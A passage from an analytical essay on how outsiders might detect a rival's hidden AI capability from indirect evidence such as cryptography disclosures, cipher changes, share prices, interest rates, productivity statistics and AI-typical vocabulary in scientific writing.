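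Quick solutions to many new problems in unrelated fields would be better evidence of a hidden capability than one great theorem, which a rival might have reached with public models, a large budget and a gifted mathematician. In the same way, a strong player might have won any one of the games that "Master" won, but nobody could have won 60 in a week at a few seconds a move. The results have to be compared with what the rival could do using the best AI it could obtain elsewhere, and that standard rises every few months.

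Observers also need to be able to check the result. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A claim that an attack is merely faster than earlier ones may need a formal proof, and experts must then judge whether the theorem means what people think it does. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any cipher in use.

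However, a rival that exploited a broken cipher would rarely publish its code. Outsiders would see only that it knew something secret, or that someone had forged a signature. Today the right guess would usually be spies or stolen documents, although German investigators were wrong to prefer that explanation. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches.

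### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Two American companies turned out to have hidden cryptographic results in the autumn of 2026, and outsiders became aware of them without seeing a broken key. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the leading laboratories were holding back major cryptographic results. Tom's Hardware describes how this grew into a rumour that one of them had cracked RSA, a widely used encryption method. An app developer posted the claim, Elon Musk replied that he had heard it from a few people, and newspapers quoted Aaronson. Most of these reports probably had common origins, so together they were only slightly stronger evidence than a single report.

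Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that on 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a scrambled version of the title of a forthcoming Anthropic paper, which anyone could use to check a guess at the title. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning, and Anthropic published its papers that evening. The most prominent result was an attack that needs a quantum computer, which does not yet exist at a useful size, and that beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

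Many people concluded that the fuss had been about nothing. Two days later the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to existing encryption. An American official said the warning concerned a different discovery from those in Anthropic's papers, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet encryption while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

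Aaronson was therefore right that the companies had something, but no public evidence supports the story about RSA. Outsiders got their evidence from people and from official warnings. They still do not know how serious the weaknesses are or how strong the models that found them are. The companies are also withholding the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection lag.

### Whether a change of ciphers gives the secret away

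A government that learns how to break a cipher will worry that others may learn it too, so it has a reason to stop using the cipher. Rivals may notice if it does. The days after the NSA's warning show how much outsiders can infer from such a change.

The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the investor Nic Carter saw two possible explanations. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind today's encryption, or the NSA was worried about Anthropic's results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind many of the newer ciphers. The NSA was still recommending lattice-based ciphers, which counts against the second explanation. The companies then said in a statement that the weaknesses did not affect the new standards, which suggests that they affect older systems such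 as RSA and elliptic curves.

Several cryptographers went further and suggested P-256, one of the curves whose seeds had caused much suspicion. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. Google and Mozilla announced within two days of the warning that they were moving away from P-256, although slightly more than half of the website certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key. Companies don't usually replace something so common without a reason, because doing so is expensive.

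But the reason may only be caution. Mozilla said it had no inside information about the discoveries, so its decision adds almost no evidence beyond the NSA's warning. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told CNA that the moves did not show that anyone believed there was a practical way to break P-256. The NSA's earlier decision, in 2015, was also inconclusive. The agency continued to recommend a larger curve of the same family, which would be odd if it had known how to break them all, and it was already preparing for quantum computers.

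Quantum computers are also an innocent reason to replace encryption quickly today. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that a rule requiring quantum-resistant encryption in new US national security purchases was due to take effect 30 days after the warning. An executive order had already moved the federal deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. The US standards agency NIST now plans to retire older methods even faster, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

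The timing of a change therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a rival that had secretly broken a cipher would hurry to replace its own version 80 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of other governments would have hurried anyway before the NSA's warning, the likelihood ratio was 16, and seeing the change would have raised the probability that the rival had broken the cipher from 5 per cent to 46. If half of them would hurry now that the NSA has told everyone to, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises only to 8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the warning almost certainly made a hurried replacement weaker evidence. A Chinese rush to replace elliptic curves in 2027 would mostly show that Chinese officials were responding to public information. China abandoning a cipher that everyone else still considered safe would be stronger evidence.

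A rival may also make no visible change. It could replace the cipher only on secret networks, or leave it in place because it believes nobody else can break it. It could strengthen a public standard without explanation, as happened with DES. An enemy who sees a change may draw no conclusion from it. In 1943, decrypted Enigma messages helped Britain discover that German codebreakers were reading its convoy cipher, so Britain introduced a new one. Germany lost a valuable source but didn't infer that the British had been reading Enigma.

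A change of ciphers is a useful signal when it is early, specific and costly, and when outsiders can find no public reason for it. They can no longer infer much from a general rush to adopt newer encryption.

### The cost of using a secret

Owners of a hidden capability know that a visible success may expose it. In the spring of 1943, American commanders wanted to use decrypted Enigma messages to attack the submarines that refuelled other U-boats at sea. The head of the Royal Navy objected, and an excerpt on Weapons and Warfare quotes his argument that losing this source would raise shipping losses by 50 to 100 per cent. The risk declined in late May, when Dönitz withdrew his submarines from the North Atlantic, and the Allies soon began to use the messages more aggressively.

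His reasoning fits a simple rule. Let *V* be the gain from using a capability once, *q* the probability that this use exposes it, and *F* the value of all its future uses, which exposure would destroy. The owner should go ahead if

*V* > *q* × *F*.

A source worth 10 units a month for another 20 months has a future value of 200. An operation with a 10 per cent risk of exposing it is worthwhile only if it gains more than 20 units. With two months left, the operation needs to gain only just over 2. The rule explains why owners limit the uses that would reveal most to outsiders, and why they take more risks when a secret will soon lose its value. A cover story lowers the risk of exposure, *q*, and so allows more use, as it did for the reconnaissance flights.

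The Germans could have made Britain's skill with Enigma nearly worthless by changing the machine, but a powerful AI model could still do research after its owner's rivals learned of it. The owner would therefore lose only part of *F* if the model were exposed, mainly through rivals' responses, such as spending more or tightening export controls. That should make owners somewhat less cautious. They need even less caution when they use the model for in-house AI research, where *q* is close to zero.

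For a weakness in a cipher, *F* is now falling. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, and others are following. A rival that has secretly found the same weaknesses has less to lose from exposure each month, so the rule implies that it should take more risks before the old ciphers disappear. Unexplained forged certificates during the transition would therefore deserve close attention. A safer option for the rival would be to decode stored messages in private, which it could do for years after everyone had changed ciphers. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

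## What prices and national statistics can reveal

A rival that keeps its best results private still has to buy things, and it may compete with publicly traded companies. Investors who know or guess what it is doing can profit by trading, and their trades move public prices. Share prices have moved on military and political secrets before governments disclosed them, although the best-known case is less clear than it sounds. Official statistics on output, productivity and jobs cover more of the economy but appear later.

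### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which material the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bombs. Colleagues who knew refused to tell him. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, recounts that Alchian looked up the likely metals in a government yearbook, found out which companies produced them, and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Most had barely moved, but shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had climbed steeply. Alchian circulated a memo correctly identifying lithium as the fuel, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

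Economists now call this method an event study. It compares a share's return (the percentage change in its price) with the return it would normally have had. One common version uses earlier data to estimate

normal return = α + β × market return,

where α is the share's own average drift and β measures how strongly it follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Analysts add up abnormal returns over several days and ask whether the total is larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce.

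Struby's *Explosive returns* fitted this model to Lithium Corporation's daily prices from January to July 1953, and found an α of −0.15 per cent and a β of 0.42. On a day when the Dow Jones average of leading American shares rose 1 per cent, the model would predict a rise of 0.27 per cent. If Lithium rose 3 per cent, the abnormal return would be 2.73 per cent, which would not be remarkable because the share typically strayed about 2.5 per cent from the prediction in a day. Over 20 trading days the typical error grows to 2.5 × √20, or about 11 per cent, so the total abnormal return has to exceed about twice that, or 22 per cent, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

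Newhard repeated Alchian's study using newspaper records of share prices. The United States first detonated a lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 28.2 per cent that month. Shares in a thorium producer and a thallium producer rose between 15 and 20 per cent, a beryllium producer's fell 5 per cent, and the Dow rose 2 or 3 per cent. Over all of 1954, Lithium Corporation's shares rose 461 per cent, while those of the other three companies rose 61 to 64 per cent.

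Most of that rise came after the test, too late to give early warning. The more relevant figure is the 73 per cent rise from $5.125 at the end of December to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test. But the Wall Street Journal had reported on 28 January that lithium was the key to a new, simpler hydrogen bomb, and investors could have been acting on that report. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to buy the shares. Manufacturers wanted lithium for greases and ceramics, and in November the company had reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier.

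The date of Alchian's study therefore matters, but his own accounts of it conflict. In one, he followed the shares through the second half of the year before the test, saw Lithium rise from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and wrote his memo in January. In another, he noticed the rise in about October, when the price had reached around $10. Neither account matches the recorded prices. The price was $3.50 at its lowest in September 1953, ended the year at $5.125, and did not pass $13 until 23 March 1954. Either Alchian misremembered the prices, or he wrote the memo after both the test and the newspaper story. Struby accepts the earlier date, while Newhard thinks the memo was most likely about Castle Bravo and dates the study to 1954.

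Even on the earlier date, the statistical evidence depends on how normal returns are defined. Using the share's average return in early 1953 as the benchmark, Struby finds that Lithium's abnormal returns became statistically significant in mid-November and mostly stayed so until mid-December. With weekly data and an adjustment for the market, only one week is significant. When Struby also uses prices from after March 1954 to estimate normal returns, the results are mostly insignificant until the end of March 1954. Lithium followed the market much more closely in the later period, with a β of 1.42, so more of its rise counts as normal. Struby notes that an insignificant result does not show that nothing unusual happened.

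Alchian's question was also fairly easy, because he knew that the bomb project existed and had a short list of possible fuels. If he started with four equally likely metals, evidence three times as likely with lithium as with any of the others would have raised the probability of lithium from 25 to 50 per cent. Equally strong evidence of a hidden AI would raise its probability from 5 to only about 14 per cent, and the observer would first have to work out which companies to watch.

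### Share prices and secret coups

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, provide stronger evidence that secret information affects share prices. They studied companies whose property foreign governments had nationalised, and which could expect to regain it if the United States or its allies overthrew those governments. They used declassified documents to identify 22 dates of secret decisions on operations in Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They estimate that shares in a company that had lost all its assets to nationalisation would have returned 9.4 per cent more than expected in the four days after a secret authorisation, and 13.4 per cent more in 16 days.

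Share prices seem to have followed the decisions themselves, not just the general political mood. When officials secretly called off an operation, the share price of a fully nationalised company would have fallen by 11.7 per cent within four days. The Cuban operations had no clear effect, perhaps because investors already expected an invasion or doubted that it would succeed.

But no company in the study had lost everything. The average loss was 17.9 per cent of a company's value, which implies a gain of only 1.6 per cent over four days. United Fruit had about 15 per cent of its assets at stake in Guatemala and gained about 2.4 per cent. Its shares typically moved by 1.2 per cent in a day, or about 2.3 per cent in four days, so the gain would not have stood out to an investor at the time. Dube and colleagues found the effect because they knew the dates decades later and could average across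 many companies and events, whereas an intelligence service looking for a hidden AI would not know which dates to examine.

Dube and colleagues could not identify who traded, but the companies had close ties to the planners. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during most of these operations, had sat on United Fruit's board. A small AI laboratory with few outside investors would have fewer such links. Insiders also faced fewer restrictions in the 1950s. Newhard notes that an American appeals court did not rule against trading on inside information until the 1960s.

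### Which prices a hidden AI would move

Lithium was an input to the bomb, so the nearest AI equivalent of a lithium producer's shares would be shares in a company that supplies a secret project. Newhard left DuPont, Westinghouse and Monsanto out of the comparison because they were too large and varied for one metal to affect their share prices. Nvidia would be a poor choice for the same reason. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips might cost $5 billion, but Nvidia sells more than that every month. The share price of a small maker of cooling equipment or optical cables would be more sensitive to one large order.

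AI suppliers' shares already rise and fall with news about the public AI boom, so a useful event study would have to compare a supplier with other AI suppliers instead of the whole market, and then look for gains that its published orders didn't explain. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal a loss of control over AI, argues that trading records, government purchases and company filings already provide baselines for spotting unusual changes, and that the problem is that too few people are looking. More analysts would probably find more unusual orders, but they would still need to find out who had placed them and why.

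The share price of the AI's owner is a less promising signal. A government laboratory has no shares, and many AI companies are private. Investors can also be slow to recognise a capability even when it is public. DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download on 20 January 2025, but Nvidia's shares only fell by 17 per cent on 27 January. If investors took a week to react to a public model, they could easily miss one they had only heard rumours about.

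Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, has suggested unexplained trading profits as a possible sign of a hidden AI. The AI's owner could profit from its better forecasts without selling a product or publishing a result. Those profits could also pay for more chips, reducing the need for customers or investors who might reveal the AI.

Luck makes trading profits hard to interpret. Let *S* be a fund's average yearly profit above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the profit typically varies from year to year. After *T* years, the fund's record is

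*z* = *S* × √*T*

standard errors above what a fund with no skill should expect. A *z* of 2 would be fairly convincing for one fund chosen in advance. But among 10,000 funds with no skill, about 230 would reach 2 by luck. To keep the chance of even one false alarm to 5 per cent, an observer would have to insist on a *z* of about 4.4. A very good fund with an *S* of 2 would need almost five years to reach that, and one with an *S* of 6 would need between six and seven months.

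A record that good would show skill, but not necessarily a secret frontier model. The Medallion fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies reportedly averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, using mathematics and ordinary computers. Others profit from publicly stated views about AI. Goldman (2025) describes Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher who became a hedge fund manager at 23 and ran a $1.5 billion fund. Someone who correctly expects an AI boom can make a fortune by buying shares in chip and power companies.

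Large profits from fast trading across many unrelated markets would be harder to explain that way than one good bet on AI. But an observer would usually see only a fund's results, often a year later. Secretive funds don't publish their trades, and the most successful ones are closed to outside investors.

### Interest rates

Interest rates affect the whole economy, so they might seem a better place to look for a transformative technology. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Lenders would therefore ask for more interest. A standard approximation is

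*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ,

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. If γ is 2 and everyone becomes certain that growth will rise from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the interest rate rises by 16 percentage points.

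Investors who thought such growth was only possible would react much less. If they saw a 5 per cent chance of 30 years of 10 per cent growth, they would pay about 5 per cent less for a 30-year bond now, because its final payment would be worth very little to them if that growth happened. The bond's yield, the yearly return to a buyer, would rise by only about 0.17 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance would raise it by about 2.3 points.

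*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely (2023)* used low interest rates as evidence against rapid progress. It called a one-year real rate of 1.2 per cent in May 2023 "utterly at odds" with the arrival of AGI within 20 years. Chow and colleagues had allowed that markets might instead be badly underestimating AI, and AI's progress since then has made that explanation more plausible.

Economists also disagree about which way interest rates should move. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a model in which rates rise before advanced AI arrives, because households' later share of AI labour depends on their wealth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by the same economist, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

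Bond-market data can also support opposite conclusions about what investors expect from AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. In a simple model, the average fall could mean that investors expected annual growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or that they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 percentage points. It could also mean that they expected AI's gains to go to wealthy people who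 save a lot, or thought AI would make US government debt safer.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI (2025)* found the opposite for open-weight models, with yields rising by roughly 0.1 percentage points around a typical release. The cumulative effect of open and closed releases together was hard to distinguish from zero. An observer would therefore struggle to tell from a move in yields whether the market had received good news about AI, bad news, or neither.

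Interest rates are unlikely to reveal a hidden capability, because they reflect what investors as a group believe and almost no investors would know about it. A few insiders might trade on the secret, but investors buy and sell around a trillion dollars of US government bonds a day, so the insiders' trades would hardly affect the price. Bond yields are therefore better evidence of how investors view public AI than of what a rival is hiding.

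### Why output and productivity respond late

If a rival uses its AI across the economy, output per hour should eventually rise. The diffusion lag, the time between a technology working and its effects appearing across an economy, has often been long. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

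Much of the delay came from the need to reorganise factories. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar pattern. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* cites economist Robert Solow's joke that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did not clearly pick up until the second half of the 1990s.

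AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, since a company can start using a new model over the internet in a day. But a hospital or bank still has to change its procedures, check the results and decide who is responsible for mistakes. This work takes up staff time, so measured productivity may even fall at first. Employment can also respond late, because companies often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and workers who leave one industry may find jobs in another.

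The output of services is harder to measure than that of goods because services such as legal advice have no standard unit. Statisticians usually estimate it by dividing customers' spending by a price index, which works badly if AI changes both the price and the way people get the work done. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a company that buys a personnel service for $10,000 and then does the same work in-house with $10 of AI. Measured output falls by $9,990, even though the same work gets done. Average wages can also mislead, because if AI replaces mostly junior staff, the average rises even when nobody gets a raise.

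A hidden AI that made services cheaper could make a rival's economy look weaker for a while. Trade figures, which record individual products, may show a change sooner than national totals do.

### AI in American productivity figures

The United States is a useful test because its companies use advanced AI openly and its statistics are detailed. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

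AI may explain part of the improvement in US productivity growth. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the strong figures for late 2025 to companies' heavy investment in AI. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, which changed where people worked and which jobs survived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also lowered its estimates of hours worked for most of 2024 and 2025 without changing its output estimates, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

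Figures for single quarters are even less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.9 per cent, and the agency later raised that to 5.2 per cent. For the fourth quarter, Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* reported an official figure of 2.8 per cent, and the outlet's *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported a later one of 1.8 per cent.

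| Quarter | Earlier estimate (% a year) | Later estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The average change is 0.7 percentage points. Suppose a hidden AI doubled productivity in industries that make up 1 per cent of a country's economy. National output would rise by about 1 per cent, or a third of a point a year if the change took three years. An analyst could not find that in one quarter's figures and would have difficulty finding it in several years of them, because the causes of an American improvement twice as large are still uncertain. Ordinary delays also matter. The Productivity Institute notes that a 43-day government shutdown delayed the figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months.

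Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for a much larger change, at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but far quicker. It follows 12 American indicators, including output growth, productivity, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. For each indicator, it fits a model to data up to 2019 and simulates the range of values expected if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. It then compares the latest one-year average with that range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

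On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of transformation. These were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the country's business assets. Four others gave mild evidence, and six were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. The laboratory saw no decisive evidence.

If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, an average of 2.4 out of 12 would reach the 80th percentile, and six or more would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. But the indicators are not independent, because several measure nearly the same thing, such as spending on software. The two strong indicators were also already rising before modern AI, and the tracker deliberately counts a continuing rise as evidence. It also counts higher interest rates as a sign of transformation, although Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell on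 good news about AI.

American economists have good data on an economy that uses AI openly, but they still can't say with confidence how much of its growth AI has caused. Finding the effect of a secret system in a rival's economy would be harder, especially if the rival also used public AI.

### When a state misreports its growth

A rival government may also publish false figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party leader and later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador that local output figures were unreliable, and that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Outsiders use similar checks. The economist Thomas Rawski pointed out that official Chinese output grew by almost 25 per cent between 1997 and 2000 while reported energy use fell by almost 13 per cent. That made the growth figures look inflated, but the energy figures were also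 wrong, and China later revised them upwards, partly because small coal mines had kept producing after they had officially closed.

Satellite measurements of lights at night can be used to check a government's growth figures without relying on its own records. Economists led by Vernon Henderson found that when a country's lights grow 10 per cent faster than usual, its output typically grows about 3 per cent faster. Luis Martínez used this relationship to compare democracies with autocracies. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did, and Martínez estimated that they exaggerated their yearly growth by about a third.

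These methods are designed to catch governments that overstate growth, but a government hiding a powerful AI might prefer to understate it. Data on lights and freight could reveal the understatement if the AI were filling new factories and warehouses. They would miss better software or drug designs, which produce hardly any extra light or cargo. Electricity figures would include the data centres but would not show what the machines were achieving.

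The CIA spent decades estimating the size of the Soviet economy. Official Soviet statistics implied that national income had grown about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985, or about 8 per cent a year. In 1987 the Soviet economist Grigory Khanin and the journalist Vasily Selyunin estimated that it had grown only six- or sevenfold, or a little over 3 per cent a year. CIA economists had long distrusted the official totals, so they built their own from counts of physical goods, such as steel and coal, and weighted each product by its estimated cost.

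The CIA was better at following changes in the Soviet economy than at estimating levels. It publicly reported a sharp Soviet slowdown in January 1964, and it recognised the longer decline of the 1970s. But in the 1980s it put the Soviet economy at about half the size of the American one, while many critics later thought that a third or less was closer. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of defence's share of Soviet output, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. It did so because it had learned that Soviet factories spent far more on each weapon than it had assumed, not because it had discovered a large number of extra weapons.

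Military spending was one of the Soviet government's largest activities, yet the CIA misjudged its cost by a factor of about two. A secret AI cluster costing $5 billion would be about 0.025 per cent of China's yearly output of roughly $20 trillion. The CIA could also check its estimates against the number of tanks and missiles it saw, but research and software can't be counted in the same way.

### A rival that uses AI only for AI research

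Baker and colleagues warn that economic effects may not become visible until a secret AI has already caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. Using the AI internally can delay the effects, and tracing them to the AI may also take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers a more hopeful view, suggesting that outsiders could estimate the capability of widely used AI fairly easily from its economic impact. It predicts that owners will deploy powerful systems widely because the benefits would be so large. The two views are compatible because the second depends on wide use, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with an owner that avoids it.

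A laboratory might spend $5 billion a year on AI research and use its best model only for that work. If the model made the staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, the laboratory would do four times as much research for the same $5 billion. Its measured output would not change, because national accounts generally value research that a company does for itself at what it cost. Even if statisticians could count the extra research at full value, it would be worth $15 billion, or 0.075 per cent of a $20 trillion economy.

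Outsiders would learn little more from prices. The laboratory sells no new product that would push down competitors' shares, and it makes no trading profits. If it uses chips it already owns, its suppliers receive no unusual orders. Observers would be about equally likely to see normal prices and statistics whether or not the project existed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A lack of economic effects is therefore little evidence against this kind of project, though it would be fair evidence that a rival was not using a powerful AI throughout its economy.

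Baker and colleagues' doubt about attribution becomes important once the owner starts using its AI more widely. Comparing productivity across countries could help. If productivity in a rival's software industry rose by 10 per cent while similar industries elsewhere gained 8 per cent from public models, only 2 percentage points would need another explanation, and better management or a change in the statistics could easily account for them. A gap of 50 points across several industries would be much stronger evidence of a hidden AI, but by then the AI would probably have been in use for some time.

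The rival could gain a good deal before that. If its research runs *m* times as fast as its competitors' for *t* years, it gains

(*m* − 1) × *t*

years of progress on them. Shortages of computing power would probably keep *m* well below the fourfold gain in staff productivity, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish. If *m* were only 2, the rival would gain 14 months in 14 months, which is the lead over its own public models that a secret Chinese system would need in order to draw level with the best unreleased American one. Outsiders would receive four or five quarterly reports on the rival's economy in that time, and the research would not noticeably change any of them.

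## Early signs in education and health

National totals are too broad to show much about a secret AI, but schools and the drug industry keep more detailed, dated records, such as homework marks, exam results, patents and trial registrations. Teachers, pupils and scientists already use public AI, often without saying so, and observers need to know how much they use it before looking for signs of anything stronger. Researchers have found ways to measure this use without asking the users.

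### Words that AI overuses

Language models use some words unusually often, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, words such as "delves" and "crucial" suddenly became more common in scientific papers. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used this change to estimate how many authors had used AI. They took 14.4 million abstracts (the summaries at the start of papers) from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and calculated what share of each year's abstracts contained each word. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how common each word would have been in 2024 without ChatGPT.

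"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which suggests that at least 4.5 per cent of all abstracts had gone through an AI model. Combining words raised that minimum to about 11 per cent, both for a group of 222 rare words and for a separate group of ten common ones.

Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same test on earlier years. The Covid pandemic made 189 words unusually common in 2021, but nearly all of them were about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Almost all of the 382 words that were unusually common in early 2024 were matters of style, such as "notably". A new disease doesn't make scientists use such words more often, so the attribution to AI is strong.

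The 11 per cent is a minimum because an author can use AI without picking up any of its favourite words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure. Let β be the share of papers written with AI help. Let *h* be the share of purely human papers that contain at least one word from a chosen list, and *a* the same share for AI-assisted papers. The share of all papers containing such a word is then

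*q* = (1 − β)*h* + β*a*, which gives β = (*q* − *h*) / (*a* − *h*).

Nobody can observe *a*, but it can't be more than 1, so β must be at least (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of abstracts, against a predicted 33 per cent. That gives 0.17 / 0.67, so AI had helped with at least 25 per cent of the abstracts. With a longer list of words, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one of them, so *a* gets close to 1 and the minimum gets close to the true value. In simulations the method came within 2 percentage points of the true value.

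Holzwarth and colleagues applied it to the full text of about 1.2 million biomedical papers. They estimate that 89 per cent of papers from December 2025 contained some AI-assisted writing, and that the annual share rose from 19 per cent in 2023 to 77 per cent in 2025. A paper can count because of one edited paragraph. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in methods sections. The prediction of what people would have written without AI gets less reliable each year, because some authors pick up the style of AI and others avoid its best-known words.

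The 2025 estimates differ widely between countries, at 85 per cent for South Korea, 82 for China and 28 for the United Kingdom. Language explains these differences better than national progress in AI does, because the figure was 37 per cent for mainly English-speaking countries together and 72 per cent for the rest. People writing in a second language have more to gain from AI editing. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at spotting and deleting its odd words. An analyst who saw only the national figures might instead conclude that British scientists had fallen far behind in AI.

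### Complaints, press releases and code

Researchers can also measure how often words appear in samples of human and AI writing, then estimate which mixture of the two best matches a large collection of documents. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to American consumer complaints, company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. By August or September 2024, AI had written or heavily altered about 18 per cent of the text in the complaints, 24 per cent on one press-release service and 14 per cent in the UN releases. The method also flagged 1.5 per cent of complaints and 2 to 3 per cent of press releases from before ChatGPT existed, which shows roughly how many false alarms to expect.

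Growth slowed sharply in late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people willing to use AI had already started, or that newer models' writing was harder to recognise. The second possibility would be a serious problem for anyone looking for a hidden model, because that model might write better than any public one.

The mixture method also depends on the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two such studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 produced estimates of 35 per cent and 18 per cent. Outsiders have no samples from a hidden model. Counting excess words is more promising because it doesn't require samples. Suppose people use a certain rare word in one abstract in 10,000, a secret model uses it in 5 per cent of the abstracts it edits, and the model edits 2 per cent of a country's 200,000 abstracts a year. The word would then appear in about 220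 abstracts instead of 20.

An analyst could notice a sudden rise in a word's use in scientific abstracts within a year. If no public model overused the word, an unfamiliar one might be in use. But Kobak and colleagues tracked more than 26,000 words, and some jump for ordinary reasons, as "zika" did in 2017. A new translation program could also overuse certain words. The signal would show only that a model was unfamiliar, not that it was capable, since weak models can overuse words too. An owner who wanted to keep a model secret would also be unlikely to let thousands of scientists polish their abstracts with it.

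Computer code can be easier to compare between countries, because a Python program looks much the same wherever its author lives. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) started with functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers trained a classifier on the resulting pairs to score how likely a function is to be AI-written. When it is given a human function and an AI function that were not in its training data, it scores the AI one higher about 96 per cent of the time.

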